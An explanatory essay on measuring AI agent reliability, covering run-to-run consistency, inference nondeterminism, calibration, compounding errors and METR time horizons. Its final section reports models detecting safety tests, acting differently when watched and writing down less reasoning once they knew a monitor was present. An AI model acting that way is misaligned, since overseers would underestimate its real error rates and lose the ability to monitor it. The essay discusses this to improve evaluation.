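It identifies four main problems. The first is turning informal requirements, such as "select a safe landing site", into rules a computer can check. A model can draft a valid formula that doesn't match the intended requirement, as the ban on pouring shows. The second is ensuring that the description matches the physical world. The third is combining proofs, test results and service records into a claim about the whole machine. The fourth is keeping that claim valid when someone updates the model or the machine moves to a new environment.

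The agenda would start with tasks where another program can check the model's answer, such as translating code or drafting a formal rule. Researchers would then work on combining checked parts, and later on whole machines that regulators could certify. Proving properties of large general-purpose models directly would come last. The agenda includes no experiments, and matching the description to the world may turn out to be as hard as verifying the model.

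## Measuring how much an agent's behaviour varies

The shop's €500 limit caps what its refund agent can pay out in a day. There is no such cap on how often the agent accepts an invented story about a broken vase, so the shop can only measure it. One good test run is weak evidence, because an agent that handles a request correctly on Monday may get the same request wrong on Tuesday.

### Repeating the same task

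Suppose two agents each succeed in 60 per cent of their attempts. The first always completes the same 60 tasks out of 100 and fails the other 40, while the second has a 60 per cent chance of completing any task. A shop could give the first agent only the tasks it can do and leave the rest to staff. It couldn't do this with the second, because every task is equally likely to fail.

Running each task five times shows the difference between the two agents. The first succeeds on all five attempts for 60 per cent of the tasks, and the second for only about 8 per cent. A test that counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts succeeds would rank the second agent higher, with 99 per cent of tasks solved against 60 per cent for the first.

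In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on 15 models five times on each task. The models date from early 2024 to mid-2026 and include GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The 165 tasks from GAIA involve searching the web and working with files, while those from τ-bench involve serving simulated airline customers. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

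If an agent succeeds at a task in a proportion *p* of its runs, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)².

This score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The first agent above would score 1 on every task and the second 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all 15 models, which often failed at tasks they had solved on another run.

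Five runs per task are enough to compare agents across many tasks, but too few to tell much about any one task. An agent that succeeds in all five could still have a failure rate as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Small samples also make erratic agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds at random half the time would score about 0.2 for consistency on average over five runs, instead of 0, because chance makes the split between successes and failures uneven.

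Agents can also reach the same result through different steps. In the Princeton tests, they chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in different orders. The amount of computing they used also varied a great deal, especially on GAIA. This variation matters to anyone who has to audit an agent's steps or set its budget, though it may not matter to a shop that only wants correct refunds.

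### Why the same request gets different answers

A language model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same output every time.

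In practice it often doesn't. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, and results still varied. (Reasoning models do not offer this setting, so some of their variation may come from ordinary sampling.)

One cause of variation is rounding, which can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. If a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model does billions of such sums.

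Rounding can make the results vary only if the computer adds numbers in a different order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this can happen because a server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change how the computer groups its sums. The answer to one user's request may therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

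These rounding differences are tiny and matter mostly when the model is close to undecided. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured them on several kinds of graphics processor and found a negligible effect on probabilities near 0 or 1, but a significant one between 0.2 and 0.8. At temperature zero, a rounding difference changes the text only if the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. But the chosen token affects everything the model writes afterwards, so switching from "approve" to "refuse" can lead to a different tool call.

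Engineers can remove this source of variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes software that produces identical output whatever else is in the batch, though it has drawbacks. The paper also lists causes outside the user's control, such as a change of processor or driver. To measure their effect on a particular model, an engineer can run the same test in different hardware and batch settings and compare the scores, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) did with 12 settings.

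### Changing the wording and the surroundings

An agent that always gives the same answer to the same text may still treat "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" differently. Customers rarely use identical words, so this variation probably matters more to the shop than variation caused by rounding.

Suppose an agent approves a borderline refund request 90 per cent of the time with one wording and 10 per cent of the time with another. If both wordings are equally common, it approves half of the requests. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 overall but only 0.09 for either wording alone. The remaining 0.16, or 64 per cent of the total, comes from the difference in wording. An engineer who tested only one wording would miss that variance and find the agent fairly consistent.

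Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each task in five ways without changing its meaning. In a second test they made tools fail 20 per cent of the time, and in a third they changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. Most agents coped well with the failures and the changed details. Rewording the tasks caused more trouble, but the effect varied greatly between models.

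The wording score compares an agent's average success before and after the wording changes, so it can miss variation between tasks. If new wording makes an agent fail ten tasks it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, its average stays the same and it gets a perfect score.

### Confidence and harm

An agent that fails at random is easier to manage if it can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong, because its operator can then send them to a person. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task, then compared the ratings with the results. They call how well the two match "predictability", a narrower meaning than engineers give the word.

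An agent is well *calibrated* if it succeeds about 80 per cent of the time when it reports 80 per cent confidence. But an agent that succeeds at 70 per cent of its tasks and reports 70 per cent confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, and the shop can't use its ratings to decide which refunds to review. The shop also needs *discrimination*, meaning that the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

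A faulty test can make a good agent look overconfident. Including the airline tasks with errors worsened calibration scores for many agents, partly because an agent that confidently gave the right answer lost points whenever the official answer was wrong.

How often an agent fails matters less than how often it does serious damage. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to find rule violations in the airline tasks and weighted each one 0.25, 0.5 or 1 by severity. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity. An agent that makes a minor mistake in 4 per cent of tasks and one that makes a severe mistake in 1 per cent would both score 0.99. A shop might accept the first agent but not the second, so it would need to see severe violations separately. In these tests, severe violations were rare and the most common ones were wrong charges or refunds.

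### More capable or more consistent?

Over the 24 months the Princeton study covers, models became much better at the tasks but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Some measures of reliability improved far more than others.

| Measure | Change in newer models |
|---|---|
| Same result when repeating a task | Little |
| Same success rate after rewording | Modest improvement |
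| Calibration | Clear improvement |
| Discrimination | Better on airline tasks, no better or worse on GAIA |
| Broken rules on airline tasks | Clearly fewer |

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways.

The consistency score itself may explain part of the result. An old model that fails at a hard task every time scores 1, while a newer one that solves it half the time scores 0. The old model is more predictable, but most users would prefer the newer one. A model that keeps improving until it nearly always succeeds will become consistent again, so the lack of progress may not last on tasks of a fixed difficulty.

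The study is limited because it used only one agent design for each set of tasks, and developers have since released newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. For now, a better average score is weak evidence that an agent will behave the same way when it repeats a task.

### Do mistakes become more erratic?

A model that always gives the same wrong answer is predictable once somebody has noticed the mistake, unlike one that gives a different wrong answer each time. Statisticians call the consistent part of the error *bias* and the part that changes from run to run *variance*. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of models' errors came from variance. It tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each.

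The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers split the attempts at the same question or programming task into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half still had a larger share of error from variance, with about the same success rate.

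Even this comparison doesn't prove that length causes erratic mistakes, since a confused model may both reason for longer and answer more randomly. When the researchers gave the models larger reasoning budgets, the share of variance fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. So extra reasoning probably isn't harmful in itself, but an attempt that runs unusually long for its task is a warning sign.

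Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed the same or rose, though the results were noisy. This share can rise even when the variance itself falls. If a small model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and a large one has an error of 0.10, of which 0.06 is variance, the share rises from 25 to 60 per cent. Someone predicting the large model's behaviour will be wrong less often, but will find it harder to guess how the model will fail.

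When the team averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. A shop could therefore have an agent judge the same refund 32 times and average the judgements before paying, but it can't average emails it has already sent to a customer.

### Does a longer unsupervised run reduce predictability?

A longer unsupervised run means more steps and fewer checks, and these have different effects. The simplest model considers only the steps. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, its errors are independent and a single error ruins the task, then its chance of completing 100 steps is

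0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The outcome of a single step is nearly certain. After 69 steps, the chance of success is about 50 per cent, so an observer can only guess the outcome. After 459 steps, it is below 1 per cent, so an observer can confidently predict failure. The observer will still find it hard to foresee which step will go wrong and what the agent will do afterwards.

Real agents can notice mistakes and repair them. If an agent makes an error on one step in a hundred but repairs nine errors out of ten, only one step in a thousand stays wrong, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent. Better recovery can therefore make a long run much more predictable, provided the agent can still undo the step.

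Errors are also rarely independent. Suppose an agent misreads the refund policy in 1 per cent of its runs, gets all 100 steps wrong in those runs, and makes no other mistakes. It still gets 99 per cent of steps right on average, but it completes 99 per cent of its runs correctly, compared with 37 per cent for an agent whose errors are independent. The shop has to test whole runs to tell the two agents apart, because testing single steps would give the same figure for both.

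Suppose somebody now inspects the work after every ten steps and sends it back if anything is wrong. The agent gets through ten steps without an error about 90 per cent of the time, so if the inspector catches every fault, the agent finishes the job with only about 11 per cent more work. If the inspector misses one faulty batch in ten, the chance of finishing without an error is still about 90 per cent.

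The inspector can be a person or a program. Programming agents can run automatic tests on their own code, and a test that catches the same faults as a person has the same effect on the result. In this model, an agent becomes less predictable when it goes too long without either kind of check. A person is needed when no program can recognise the fault, as with the invented story about the vase.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that because human reviewers can catch errors, an agent that fails unpredictably at 10 per cent of its tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Neither they nor Hägele and colleagues compared the same model with and without human approval, so neither study isolates the effect of autonomy.

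A direct test would be to give one agent the same tasks with and without managers' approval, repeat each task many times and compare how widely the outcomes vary. Requiring approval could even increase the variation if managers disagree, or if they get tired and stop reading the requests.

### What time horizons measure

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task an agent can handle. An agent's *50 per cent time horizon* is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks at which the agent succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now succeed half the time at tasks that take a person several working days.

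The 50 per cent horizon measures an agent's success, not its predictability. An agent that always solves half the tasks of that length and always fails the rest has the same horizon as one that has an even chance of solving each task. A longer horizon means an agent is more likely to succeed at a task of a given length. But if people respond by giving agents longer tasks, the outcomes may be as uncertain as before.

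Even an agent with a long horizon can do only short tasks reliably. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 24 hours, meaning that it succeeds half the time at tasks of that length, and makes errors at a constant rate. It would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks of about 7.7 hours, and 99 per cent of the time at tasks of about 21 minutes. Real success rates need not follow this curve, so a company that needs 99 per cent reliability should measure directly how long a task the agent can do at that rate.

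The horizons are uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, estimates about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Long tasks are scarce, and researchers have often had to guess how long people would need for them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in those human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The rate of progress is therefore easier to estimate than a particular model's horizon.

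Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always represent the same amount of progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that raising the horizon tenfold from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it tenfold again to 5 hours.

Success on test tasks may also be a poor guide to ordinary work, where nobody has prepared a clear goal and an automatic way to check the answer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes a comparison by the investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. Naam estimated that the horizon for real work at an 80 per cent success rate was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

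### When a model suspects a test

All these measurements rely on an agent behaving the same way in tests as in service. Unlike aircraft and thermostats, language models can increasingly recognise a test. OpenAI has said that its newer models often can, and AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that unrealistic data or tool responses can reveal that a model is being tested.

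*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, concludes that several of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of its runs in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

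A model that considers this possibility may still behave as it would otherwise, but some evidence suggests that observation changes what models do. The same report describes a test in which OpenAI's agents wrote down much less of their reasoning after learning that a monitor was watching.

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 0.1 per cent of runs when it suspects a test and in 2 per cent when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of test runs, engineers will measure a rate of about 0.18 per cent. If it suspects a test in only 10 per cent of real cases, the rate in service will be about 1.8 per cent, ten times as high. More test runs would make engineers more certain of the lower figure without revealing the higher rate in service.

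Engineers can make tests more realistic, but a capable model may notice details that they missed. Engineers can also measure the agent at work. If the shop checks 300 refunds chosen at random from the agent's real cases and finds no mistakes, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 of the agent's refunds are wrong. That figure holds only while the model, its instructions and the customers stay much the same, and the shop has to let the agent issue real refunds to collect the evidence. The €500 limit restricts how much money the shop can lose in the process, whether or not the agent suspects a test.
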